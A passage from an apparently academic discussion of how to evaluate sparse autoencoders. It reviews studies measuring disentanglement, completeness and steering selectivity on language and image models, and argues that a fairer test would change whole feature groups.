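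Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, generated English sentences from a grammar that controlled four concepts: voice, tense, sentiment and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder on the activations of two language models, using about 382,000 sentences, and tested the autoencoders on 1,007 more. The encoder scores were high for disentanglement (most features tracked one concept) and informativeness (the features together retained all four). Only completeness was low, and it generally took about ten features to predict a concept as well as possible.

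They then tested the features' effects, which is closer to testing a decoder. For each concept, they set its most correlated feature to five times the highest value seen in training, decoded the result back into the model, and measured the change in every concept at the final layer. *Selectivity* is the effect on the intended concept divided by the sum of the effects on the values of all the other concepts. For a standard sparse autoencoder on the smaller model, mean selectivity was 0.29, so the side effects added up to more than three times the intended effect. The best type of autoencoder on that model reached 0.84. These figures make the problem look somewhat worse than it is, because the sum adds up small effects on seven or more values, such as "past tense" and "negative sentiment".

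Changing two features at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, with an R² of at least 0.98 between predicted and actual changes, so the side effects did not come from interactions between features. Mueller and colleagues conclude that a lack of interaction doesn't make features selective. In the rotated linear decoder, for example, the effects of the latents add perfectly, yet each latent changes both factors.

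The experiment shows that a high encoder score doesn't guarantee control over single concepts, but not that these decoders fail Definition 2. If a concept occupies ten features, its slot is the whole group, and changing one of them alone may produce a code that no sentence would. Setting a feature to five times its maximum certainly does. The definition doesn't constrain the decoder on such codes. A fairer test would change the whole group from its values for one sentence to its values for another that differs only in that concept.

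Pairs of this kind already exist for images. Klotz (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, matches features to attributes that people have labelled, then uses synthetic pairs of images that differ in only one attribute to check whether the matched feature responds selectively and in the right direction. This tests the encoder condition almost directly. For sparse autoencoders trained on the image models CLIP and DINOv2, having many more features than input dimensions could make the results worse, and a moderate number of features worked best.

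The result still depends on which attributes people chose to label, as it did for the rectangles.
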